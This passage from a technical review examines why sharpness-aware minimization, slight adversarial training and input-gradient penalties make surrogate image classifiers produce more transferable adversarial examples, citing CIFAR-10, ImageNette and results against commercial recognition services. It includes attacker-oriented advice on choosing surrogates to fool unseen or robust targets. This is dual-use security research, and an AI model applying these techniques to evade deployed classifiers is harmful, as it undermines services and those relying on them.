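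To measure the tradeoff between smoothness and gradient similarity, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of length 0.01 to 1, and ResNet-50s on ImageNette with lengths of 0.05 to 5. With small perturbations, curvature fell steeply and similarity only slightly. With larger ones, the models were already so smooth that curvature could fall little further, but similarity kept declining. The transfer rate rose while smoothness was improving quickly and fell once smoothness had leveled off.

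The same rise and fall appeared on commercial image-recognition services. At 8/255, adversarial images from a standard ImageNette surrogate fooled Alibaba's service 18.6% of the time. The rate was 35.0% when the surrogate's training used perturbations of length 1 and 15.6% when it used length 5. On Baidu's service, the three rates were 30.0%, 38.2% and 22.2%. At 16/255, however, the length-5 surrogate fooled Alibaba's service more often than the standard one (60.0% versus 52.2%), so how much adversarial training is too much depends on the attack's budget.

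This pattern may explain a negative result in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resist direct attack and uses one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer rate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. If all these models are already smooth, further robustness should add little to transfer. But with only ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a moderate relationship may exist in either direction.

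### The role of the training data

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in gradient similarity between an adversarially trained surrogate and its target to a shift in the training data. On a common view, natural images occupy a thin, curved region within the space of all possible pixel values. Many adversarial images lie outside this region, and a larger perturbation budget allows more of them to. The surrogate therefore learns from a distribution that the target was not trained on, and Zhang and colleagues suppose that models trained on different distributions have less similar gradients.

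They tested this supposition with four kinds of data augmentation. Cutout blanks out part of an image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Label smoothing changes only the label, moving some probability from the correct class to the others. If the supposition is right, all four should reduce similarity to a target with standard training.

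| Surrogate's training | Similarity to VGG16 | Accuracy, strongest version | Transfer rate, weakest version | Transfer rate, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 94.4% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 95.8% | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 94.4% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 95.9% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 96.1% | 34.7% | 18.5% |

*ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, from Zhang and colleagues. Transfer rates are for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 at 4/255.*

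All four augmentations reduced similarity on CIFAR-10, and the three that change the labels reduced it most. On ImageNette, where the surrogates started from pretrained weights, Cutout left similarity almost unchanged, but the other three again reduced it considerably. Three of the four augmentations also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 while lowering the transfer rate, which is further evidence that a more accurate surrogate does not necessarily transfer better.

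Label smoothing separates the two properties most clearly because it made the surrogate smoother on both datasets but cut its gradient similarity to the target by two-thirds. This loss of similarity is presumably why its transfer rate was far below that of standard training. The other three mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so either property could explain their low transfer rates.

These tests support the general claim about training distributions better than the specific claim about adversarial images. Cutout is the closest comparison because, like adversarial training, it changes the images and keeps the labels, but it had the weakest effect. A more direct test would compare ordinary adversarial training with a version that uses only realistic-looking perturbations, at the same budget. If images outside the natural region cause the decline in similarity, the decline should be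 much smaller with realistic-looking perturbations.

### SAM and penalties on the input

SAM doesn't alter the training data, so by this reasoning it should be able to smooth a surrogate without the same loss of similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the explicit penalty on the weight gradient and with two penalties on gradients with respect to the input. The input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of $\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2$ to the loss. Jacobian regularization adds a multiple of $\|\nabla_x f\|_F$, where $f$ is the vector of raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities, so it discourages large changes in any class score, not just in the loss, when the image changes slightly.

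Both input penalties omit the Hessian because computing it would take too long. They rely on an approximation in which the curvature is at most about the square of the gradient's length, so shortening the gradient should also reduce the curvature.

All four methods made the surrogate smoother than standard training did, and stronger settings generally increased the effect. The two input penalties smoothed it much more than SAM or the explicit weight-gradient penalty did, particularly on CIFAR-10. Flattening the loss in weight space does smooth it in image space, but Zhang and colleagues call the effect marginal and unstable.

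| Surrogate | Similarity to VGG16 | CIFAR-10, VGG16, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 4/255 | ImageNette, Xception, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.141 | 42.3% | 54.3% | 18.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5% | 64.9% | 20.5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Jacobian regularization | 0.185 | 65.8% | 74.2% | 56.0% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 76.1% | 34.7% |
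| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 0.219 | 70.1% | 83.1% | 65.9% |

*Gradient similarity on CIFAR-10 and untargeted transfer rates, from Zhang and colleagues.*

SAM's advantage is that it makes the surrogate's gradients more similar to the target's. It raised gradient cosine similarity with VGG16 by 0.055, a 39% increase, and the transfer rate against VGG16 by 22 percentage points. The input-gradient penalty barely changed the cosine similarity but still raised the transfer rate by 13 points, which suggests that smoothness helps even without greater similarity.

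Jacobian regularization strongly smooths the surrogate and also raises the cosine similarity between its gradients and the target's by 0.044, nearly as much as SAM does. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of the same architecture, only SAM improved gradient alignment for every type of target training. Between ResNet-18 and VGG16, Jacobian regularization also improved it for all six types. They don't know why SAM improves alignment, but they suggest that a model trained with SAM may behave like an average over many models.

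On CIFAR-10, SAM beat Jacobian regularization in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and did at least as well as the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12. On ImageNette, it lost to Jacobian regularization in all 12 and to the input-gradient penalty in 11. The table gives similarities only for CIFAR-10, so they can't explain the reversal. Tuning may be partly responsible, since the ImageNette surrogate used the smallest SAM radius that Zhang and colleagues tried on that dataset. The datasets also differ in image size, in the target architectures and in whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights.

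### Combining SAM with an input penalty

Because SAM and the input penalties have different strengths, Zhang and colleagues tried them together. They first had to judge, without access to a target, which methods favor gradient similarity, so they compared surrogates of the same architecture. They argued from the triangle inequality for angles that the results should carry over to other architectures, but the inequality is too weak for this when the angles are large. If model A's gradient is 80 degrees from B's, and B's is 80 degrees from C's, the angle between A's and C's could be anything from 0 to 160 degrees. A later measurement against VGG16 provides better support, since SAM with Jacobian regularization had the highest cosine similarity of any surrogate, 0.219.

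This combination also had the highest untargeted transfer rate against all four CIFAR-10 targets at 4/255, averaging 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for SAM and 74.2% for Jacobian regularization. On ImageNette at 8/255, averages over the four targets were 52.1% for SAM, 69.8% for Jacobian regularization and 77.3% for the two combined. SAM with the input-gradient penalty did slightly better, at 78.1%. An attacker who didn't know which method suited the dataset would lose little by combining SAM with Jacobian regularization.

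The advantage is larger in targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial images made the target model predict the chosen class 46.1% of the time when the surrogate had standard training, 77.7% with SAM at a modest radius, and 87.0% with SAM and Jacobian regularization, averaged over the four targets. On ImageNette, the averages were 10.0%, 24.7% and 52.1%, and much of the combined gain there comes from Jacobian regularization, which reached 45.8% alone.

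The benefit varies widely across commercial services. Against Alibaba's, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding the input-gradient penalty to SAM raised the attack success rate from 36.2% to 55.8%. Against Amazon's, the best surrogate reached 11.4%, compared with 9.4% for standard training.

### Which property matters more at which budget

Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each target and budget to measure how much of the variation in transfer the two properties explain. They also computed each property's correlation with the transfer rate.

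| Target | Measure | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | correlation with similarity | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| | correlation with smoothness | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | variance explained by both | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Xception, ImageNette | correlation with similarity | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | correlation with smoothness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | variance explained by both | 69% | 70% | 75% |

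*From Zhang and colleagues' regressions. The positive correlations with smoothness imply that higher values stand for smoother models here.*

Across the 24 combinations of target and budget, input smoothness and gradient similarity to the target together explained between 69% and 92% of the variance. Adding accuracy and the success rate against the surrogate itself improved the fit only slightly.

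Similarity matters most at small budgets, and smoothness becomes more important as the budget grows. For the ResNet-50 target, similarity alone explains about 83% of the variance at 4/255 but 58% at 16/255, and smoothness makes up most of the difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, a small budget hardly moves the image from its starting point, so the attack depends on the gradient's direction there. At a larger budget, that direction helps only if it remains valid further away. The shift is much weaker on ImageNette, where similarity had the higher correlation at every budget. On CIFAR-10, smoothness overtook similarity at 16/255 for two of the four targets.

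The combination of SAM with the input-gradient penalty provides a more direct check. Adding the penalty to SAM lowers the cosine with VGG16 from 0.196 to 0.153 and should make the surrogate smoother. Similarity is supposed to matter most at small budgets, so the penalty should hurt there and help at large ones. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where success rates are low enough to leave room for differences, this is what happened:

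| Surrogate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 38.5% | 77.7% | 94.0% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 27.1% | 80.0% | 99.0% |

*Targeted transfer rates averaged over four CIFAR-10 targets, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results.*

Slight adversarial training overtakes SAM on ImageNet and ImageNette as the budget increases, possibly because it directly increases input smoothness and so should gain more from a larger budget.

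Many of the surrogates in these regressions used data augmentation, which greatly lowers similarity and transfer, so the regressions may fit well partly because they separate these surrogates from the rest. Differences among good surrogates could be much harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues also compared only accurate surrogates under a strong attack, so the weak correlations with accuracy and with success against the surrogate don't show that these factors never matter. Each target and budget has its own regression, so the results don't provide a formula for predicting transfer to a new target.

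*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that learn a function for each connection instead of using fixed activations. The version built on Fourier series had the steepest loss surface and produced the least transferable adversarial images. The paper also links poor transfer to less consistent gradient directions between models. Because it compares different types of network, other properties vary along with smoothness and gradient similarity.

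### Targets trained in other ways

All the results so far are for targets with standard training. A real target might use augmentation or adversarial training, and an attacker might expect to do best by training the surrogate in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with VGG16 targets and ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10:

| Target's training | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained like the target | SAM and Jacobian regularization |
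|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% | 94.5% |

*Untargeted transfer rates, from Zhang and colleagues.*

SAM with Jacobian regularization beat the matching surrogate against five of the six targets. Against the remaining target, which had the larger adversarial training budget, the matching surrogate was better by more than 22 points. Zhang and colleagues report that SAM with the input-gradient penalty did even better against that target, so one of the two SAM combinations was always best. An attacker who knows only that a target is robust should probably choose the input-gradient penalty over Jacobian regularization.

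Greater gradient similarity to the target doesn't always improve transfer. The cosine similarity between a standard surrogate's gradients and a Mixup target's was only 0.038. Training the surrogate with Mixup raised it to 0.160 but lowered the transfer rate from 69.3% to 54.4%. Mixup mostly makes CIFAR-10 models less smooth, which plausibly explains the lower transfer rate if both measurements used the same surrogates. None of the six targets was trained with SAM, so the results can't show whether a SAM surrogate's advantage would disappear or grow against a SAM target.

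*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) considers the two properties from the defender's side. It argues that a target resists transfer attacks better if it is less smooth and its gradients differ more from the surrogate's, while a smoother target better resists query attacks. A defender would then have to choose which threat to prioritize, and could tune ordinary training settings to suit. The table above doesn't settle the argument. Adversarial training at the larger budget should produce a smoother VGG16, yet the standard surrogate fooled that model only 22.5% of the time, compared with 51.3% at the smaller budget. But adversarial training also trains the target to classify altered images correctly, so smoothness can't account for the whole difference.

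### Similarity at a large SAM radius

SAM may have a turning point similar to that of adversarial training, a radius at which smoothness has stopped improving and similarity has begun to fall, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it does. On CIFAR-10 they trained surrogates with radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, all below the range of large-radius SAM. The transfer rates above are for 0.1. On ImageNette their radii went well beyond that range, but they reported transfer only for the smallest. Larger radii generally made the models smoother. They don't report similarity for each radius on either dataset.

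In Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep, transfer fell at radii above 0.5. This could be due to a loss of similarity or to training no longer converging properly. The shift in training data that Zhang and colleagues blame in adversarial training can't be the reason, because SAM uses the same images at every radius. Measuring each surrogate's curvature and gradient cosine similarity to the target would help to separate these possibilities. If similarity keeps rising up to a radius of 0.4, that would explain why a radius too large for the best accuracy still improves transfer. If similarity peaks near 0.1, the further gain in transfer must come from smoothness or another factor.

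## Why flat regions of weight space might give transferable examples

Gubri and colleagues argue that standard training ends in a narrow hole in the loss, where the network's features are specific to that network, and that SAM with a large radius improves transfer by avoiding such holes. They show that transfer and sharpness change together during standard training, but they did not measure the sharpness of a SAM surrogate. Several other explanations fit the same transfer rates. Sharpness is also a questionable cause, because a network's sharpness can change while the adversarial images made on it stay the same.

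### The sharp-minima argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Late in standard training, SGD settles into a deep, sharp minimum.
2. The features that the network has learned there are specific to that network.
3. SAM with a large radius keeps training out of such minima, because a narrow hole has a high loss somewhere within the radius.
4. The resulting surrogate has more generic features, so its gradients also raise the loss of other models.

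This argument came from asking why early stopping improves a surrogate. Earlier papers explained the improvement with robust and non-robust features. A feature is a pattern in the image that predicts the class, and it is robust if it still does so after a small adversarial change. On this view, networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, so a surrogate stopped early has more in common with other models.

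Gubri and colleagues tested the earlier explanation with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Transfer rates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then fell, whether the surrogate was trained on robust features, non-robust features or ordinary images. Under the earlier explanation, the surrogate trained on non-robust features should have kept improving. They also trained a surrogate on ordinary images and used it to attack four ResNet-50s, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust ones. The surrogate from the same training epoch worked best against all four.

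These results are evidence against the idea that late training hurts transfer because the surrogate gradually switches from robust to non-robust features. Robust features may still help a surrogate, since the experiments cover only how features develop during training.

### Transfer and sharpness after a cut in the learning rate

The evidence for sharp minima late in training is that the best surrogates usually came soon after a cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, where the rate fell tenfold after epochs 50 and 100, the best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from epochs 51 to 55. On ImageNet, where the cuts came after epochs 30 and 60, the best epochs were 31, 35, 62 and 67. The two vision transformers were an exception, as transfer to them stayed low and level after the second cut.

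To check that the learning-rate cut itself mattered, Gubri and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 surrogates, each with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the cut each time, though the peak was smaller for the cut at epoch 25, when the network had not finished its initial convergence. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. The cut very likely causes the peak, since moving one moved the other.

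The role of sharpness is less certain. Two measures of it, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, dropped abruptly after each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly while transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues picture the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley while the learning rate is high, descending into the valley after the cut, and eventually falling into a sharp hole at the bottom.

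They tested the first part of this explanation with a measure from Schneider and colleagues. It is close to zero when a training step lands at the lowest point along its direction and positive when the step overshoots. They computed it at every fourth step, and the average was lower after each cut than before it. The p-value was below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ for the first cut and 0.004 for the second. The test treats the steps as independent, but neighboring steps in a training run probably aren't, so these p-values may be too small. The measure also describes only how the weights move, so it doesn't show that this movement affects transfer.

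Cutting the learning rate lowers the training loss, makes the weights move less, and usually makes the model more confident. Any of these could contribute to the peak in transfer, and overconfidence could contribute to the later decline. One could isolate the effect of sharpness by continuing training after the cut with a penalty on the Hessian's trace. If the loss kept falling but transfer no longer declined, the sharp-minima explanation would be much more convincing.

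### What is measured and what is inferred

The sharpness measurements cover only standard training on CIFAR-10, so the claim that SAM surrogates are flatter is an inference from SAM's objective and earlier work on accuracy.

Gubri and colleagues also use transfer as a proxy for the similarity of two networks' features, without independently measuring how specific each network's features are. This is reasonable when comparing robust with non-robust features, but it is circular here because specific features can't explain poor transfer if poor transfer is the evidence that the features are specific. An independent check would compare the two networks' activations or gradients on unaltered images.

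Zhang and colleagues made such a check by measuring gradient cosines. They found that SAM brought the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's, which supports the last step of the argument. But their radius was well below 0.3, and the measurement doesn't show whether flatness was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that SAM keeps training out of bad minima. They trained finished CIFAR-10 surrogates further at a constant learning rate of 0.05 and attacked the intermediate models together.

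| Original training | Further training | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | none | 76.8% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| SAM | SGD | 70.8% | 57.2% | 69.2% | 84.2% |
| SAM | SAM | 81.5% | 69.5% | 79.8% | 91.6% |
| Standard | SAM | 79.5% | 66.8% | 79.8% | 92.3% |

*Untargeted transfer rates at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Further training with SGD made the SAM surrogate worse, even though attacking several models together usually helps. The drop is about the same size as the variation between runs for ResNet-50 and VGG16, but clearly larger for Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SGD leaves the favorable basin that SAM found.

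In the last row, a standard model trained further with SAM did about as well as one trained with SAM throughout. So SAM may be able to move the weights out of a poor region that SGD has reached, as well as keep them from entering one. Zhang and colleagues did not report the sharpness of these models or the loss on the path between them, so the explanation in terms of basins remains an interpretation.

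### A shift between the two loss surfaces

In 2022, Gubri and colleagues proposed the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis to explain why flat minima give better surrogates. Under this hypothesis, the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced. The same displacement raises the loss far less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, as in the earlier example of two valleys.

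The argument for flatness makes more sense in image space than in weight space when the surrogate and target have different architectures, because the two models don't have the same set of weights. An adversarial image lies near a high point of the surrogate's loss, and the target's loss may have its high point at a slightly different image. A broad high point on the surrogate is more likely to cover both images. Flat weights would then help only if they also broadened the surrogate's high points in image space.

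*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* develops a similar theory for images, in which an adversarial image in a flat region transfers better once the shift between surrogates and target is under control. In the experiments, computing the most damaging perturbation separately for each surrogate worked better than using one shared perturbation, which suggests that each surrogate needs its own test of flatness. The paper supports the idea that flatness around the image matters, but it doesn't show that SAM training produces that flatness.

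One could test whether misalignment explains SAM's benefit by crafting adversarial images on standard and SAM surrogates, perturbing them slightly, and measuring how quickly each surrogate's loss falls. The loss should fall more slowly for the SAM images, which would mean they lie on broader maxima. One could then compare how well images from the two surrogates transfer when their maxima are equally broad. If they transfer equally well, misalignment is enough to explain the benefit, but if the SAM images still transfer better, more generic features are the likelier reason.

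### Averaging over many models

Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacking one SAM model may be somewhat like attacking many models at once. Bayesian training estimates a distribution of plausible weights, and two studies they cite found that attacking several models drawn from such a distribution greatly improves transfer. They also cite a theoretical result that SAM's objective is a relaxation of the Bayesian one. They call their interpretation "merely intuitive and speculative".

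If the weights vary randomly around a minimum, the loss rises on average in proportion to the Hessian's trace, so the average loss is low only if the minimum has both low loss and low curvature. SAM instead minimizes the worst loss in the neighborhood, which is at least as high as the average there.

Averaging the models in SAM's neighborhood would combine networks that make nearly the same predictions, whereas separately trained networks can disagree a lot. Even at a large radius, a random perturbation hardly changes any single weight. If SAM acts like an ensemble, it must find features that separate training runs share, and the small neighborhood doesn't explain why it would find them.

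The gradient measurements give a rough idea of how large an ensemble SAM would have to imitate. Suppose the gradients of $N$ standard surrogates all have the same length and a cosine of $a$ with each other, and each has a cosine of $c$ with the target's gradient. The cosine between their average and the target's gradient is then

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)a}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues measured $c = 0.141$ for VGG16. If $a$ has the same value, two surrogates give a cosine of 0.187 and three give 0.216. The SAM surrogate's cosine of 0.196 is between the two. Surrogates that share an architecture are probably more alike than $c = 0.141$ implies, in which case it would take somewhat more of them to match SAM.

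A direct test of why SAM helps would compare an ensemble of SAM surrogates with an ensemble of many independently trained standard models. If SAM helps by approximating an average over training runs, its ensemble should transfer only slightly better, because attacking the standard ensemble already averages gradients across runs. If SAM instead removes a defect that standard training gives every model, its ensemble should transfer clearly better.

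### SAM as a source of slight robustness

SAM also makes a classifier somewhat harder to fool, even though it trains only on unaltered images. It might therefore produce good surrogates for the same reason as slight adversarial training. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on CIFAR-100 at several of the radii that Gubri and colleagues tried:

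| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, 1/255 | Accuracy under attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| SAM, radius 0.2 | 78.5% | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% |

*Results on CIFAR-100, from Wei and colleagues. The attacks use the classifier's own gradients.*

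SAM with a radius of 0.4 doubled accuracy under the weaker attack. Adversarial training with a budget of only 1/255 made the model far more robust than SAM did, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Under an attack at 1/255, a ResNet-18 classified 37.9% of images correctly with standard training, 46.2% with SAM at a radius of 0.1 and 56.4% at a radius of 0.4.

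Both papers explain the effect with a simple linear classifier. One robust feature matches the label with probability $p$, and a small change to the input can't reverse it. Each of $n$ weak features equals the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise, so an attacker can easily reverse its average. Let $W$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. In the version by Zhang, He and colleagues, standard training gives

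$$W = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with a budget of $\epsilon$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$, which makes $W$ larger. SAM with a small radius $\rho$ multiplies $W$ by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2$. A radius of 0.4 raises $W$ by 11%, the same as adversarial training with a budget of about a tenth of $\eta$. So in this model SAM shifts weight toward robust features, but it needs a large radius to match a small adversarial budget.

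The linear model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but probably not its size. Under this model, doubling the radius should roughly quadruple SAM's effect on $W$. In the CIFAR-100 results, each doubling multiplied the gain in accuracy under the weaker attack by only about 1.6. This doesn't refute the model, because accuracy under attack need not rise in proportion to $W$. A radius in a linear classifier also has no clear equivalent in a ResNet.

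Robustness and transfer respond differently to the radius. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.1 gives about 45% of the robustness gained at 0.4, but in Gubri and colleagues' sweep it gives about 90% of the gain in transfer. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that transfer doesn't simply follow robustness.

Slight robustness also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation because slight adversarial training and large-radius SAM do best against different ImageNet targets. If both methods improved the surrogate in the same way and to a similar degree, their strengths should be more similar. SAM's lead on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because it's unclear which surrogate was more robust. Gubri and colleagues trained the adversarial surrogate there with perturbations of length at most 0.025, less than half the smallest length that Wei and colleagues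 tested.

A fairer test would tune the adversarial budget until the adversarially trained surrogate resisted direct attacks as well as the one trained with a SAM radius of 0.4, then compare how well their examples transfer. Equal transfer rates against every target would favor slight robustness as the explanation. Another test would use architectures on which SAM hardly improves robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues found that SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, by 11.9 percentage points on a ResNet-18 but by only 2.4 on a WideResNet. If robustness is the main reason SAM improves transfer, SAM should improve it much less for a WideResNet surrogate than for a ResNet-18.

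Robustness and flatness are hard to separate because adversarial training can change both. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that variants of adversarial training that gave more robust models also led to flatter minima. Stopping training early had a similar effect. But they measured flatness in the loss on adversarial images, while SAM usually flattens the loss on ordinary ones. A model can have one kind of flatness without the other, so the result doesn't show that a slightly robust surrogate and a SAM surrogate are flat in the same way.

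### Smoothing that carries over from weights to images

SAM may also improve transfer by making the loss smoother in image space. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that regularizing gradients with respect to the weights also restrains gradients with respect to the input. The first layer of a network shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer computes $z = Wx$, where $W$ is now its matrix of weights, and let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Then

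$$\nabla_W L = d\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top d,$$

and therefore

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F.$$

For a given image and a given size of $W$, a shorter weight gradient puts a lower ceiling on the image gradient.

This ceiling may have little effect in practice, for at least two reasons. First, SAM responds to the gradient of all layers together, so it can shrink that gradient without much effect on the first layer. Second, SAM uses the average gradient of a group of images, while the inequality applies only to individual images. Individual gradients can cancel in the average even when each is large.

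This fits the marginal smoothing that Zhang and colleagues found. SAM usually beat the much smoother surrogates on CIFAR-10, so extra smoothness can't explain most of its advantage there, at least at modest radii.

Computing a separate weight perturbation for each image would test whether smoothing carries over from weight space to image space, because gradients could no longer cancel within a group. If it does, the surrogate should become smoother in image space and transfer better at the same radius. Measuring gradient similarity as well would show whether smoothness was responsible for the better transfer.

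In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the flatness of a network's penultimate layer and conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. A flat model may resist very small changes to an image but still fail under larger ones. Their result concerns attacks on the flat model itself. A transfer attack needs examples made with the surrogate's gradients to fool another model, and local robustness doesn't guarantee that.

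### Sharpness can change while the network stays the same

The rescaling of ReLU networks described earlier leads to a more basic objection. Suppose a network with two positive weights computes $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ and should output 1 for $x=1$. Its squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and at any minimum the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This eigenvalue is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1, although the two networks give the same output for every $x$.

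Any attack that uses only the network's outputs and image gradients would produce the same images on both versions, so their transfer rates would be identical even though one is about 50 times as sharp as the other. Sharpness measured this way therefore can't determine transfer by itself.

The objection is weaker in practice than the example suggests, because weight decay penalizes $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and so favors the version with two equal weights. Differences in sharpness between surrogates trained with the same weight decay may therefore still reflect differences in what the networks compute. ASAM, whose neighborhood rescales with the weights, also transferred better with a larger radius, so the benefit is evidently not limited to a method that depends on the scale of the weights.

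Weight rescaling could still affect the evidence from standard training. When batch normalization follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by a constant leaves the output essentially unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by the square of the constant. Gubri and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.0005 and, after the first learning-rate cut, a learning rate of 0.01. With batches of 128, weight decay alone then shrinks the weights by about 0.2% per epoch, or 9% over 50 epochs. That would raise the curvature by about 22% without changing any prediction.

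Gradient steps can offset some of this shrinkage, so 22% is only a rough guide. But part of the slow rise in sharpness may come from smaller weights and be unrelated to the decline in transfer. The abrupt drop just after a cut is harder to explain by shrinking weights, which would raise the curvature. Recording weight size alongside the Hessian would separate the two effects.

### The dispute over flatness and generalization

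Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether flatness helps a model classify new images. They cite *A modern look at the relationship between sharpness and generalization*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), and Wen, Li and Ma (2023), who state in their title that sharpness-minimization algorithms "do not only minimize sharpness". If SAM has other useful effects, its success is weak evidence that flatness is the cause. Gubri and colleagues suggest studying how these other effects relate to transfer.

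In the 2025 study of 240 ResNet-18s, SAM's benefits often came with greater sharpness, which adds to the doubt about whether flatness improves accuracy. Flatness could still matter for transfer, since a large radius improved transfer even where it lowered accuracy.

In Gubri and colleagues' results, SWA improved transfer by only three or four percentage points, although it is supposed to find flatter solutions than SGD. Either the SWA surrogates were not much flatter, or flatness explains only part of SAM's effect on transfer. Measuring the surrogates' sharpness in a way that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights would distinguish these possibilities. Measuring many surrogates would also show whether flatter models transfer better within each training method. If sharpness predicted transfer only when comparing SAM with SGD, some other effect of SAM would be the more likely cause of its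 better transfer.

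## Combination with attack algorithms and with ensembles

Large-radius SAM changes only the surrogate, so an attacker can combine it with a better attack. Gubri and colleagues tested nine established attack techniques on ImageNet. Replacing the standard surrogate with the large-radius one raised the average transfer rate of each technique, by 0.4 to 35.5 percentage points. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which also seeks flatness but around the adversarial image rather than in the weights, still gained 30 points at 4/255. The technique that gained almost nothing collects extra sets of weights by training the surrogate further with SGD, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this extra training undoes much of SAM's benefit.

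### Reverse adversarial perturbation

SAM looks for weights whose worst neighbor still has a low loss. RAP, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for an adversarial image whose least harmful neighbor still has a high loss:

$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n} L(w;\,x+n,\,y).$$

The weights $w$ stay fixed. At each step, the attack first searches for the small change $n$ to the image $x$ that does most to restore the correct answer. It then updates $x$ with the gradient computed at $x+n$. An image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss scores badly because a small change is enough to lower the loss. An image on a broad plateau should transfer better, by the misalignment argument above.

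In Gubri and colleagues' version, the inner search takes five steps and can change each pixel value by up to two-thirds of the attack's budget. The search begins only at the tenth step of the attack, because their preliminary tests confirmed Qin and colleagues' finding that starting immediately works less well. A 50-step attack computes 255 gradients per image, about five times as many as BIM.

### A SAM step applied to the image

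Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Common Weakness Attack. Its SAM-like component modifies the image while attacking several finished models together:

1. Average the models' raw class scores and compute the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the image.
2. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the attack slightly worse.
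3. Compute the gradient again at this weakened image and take a larger step that raises the loss.
4. Use the total movement from steps 2 and 3 as the update, usually with momentum from earlier updates.

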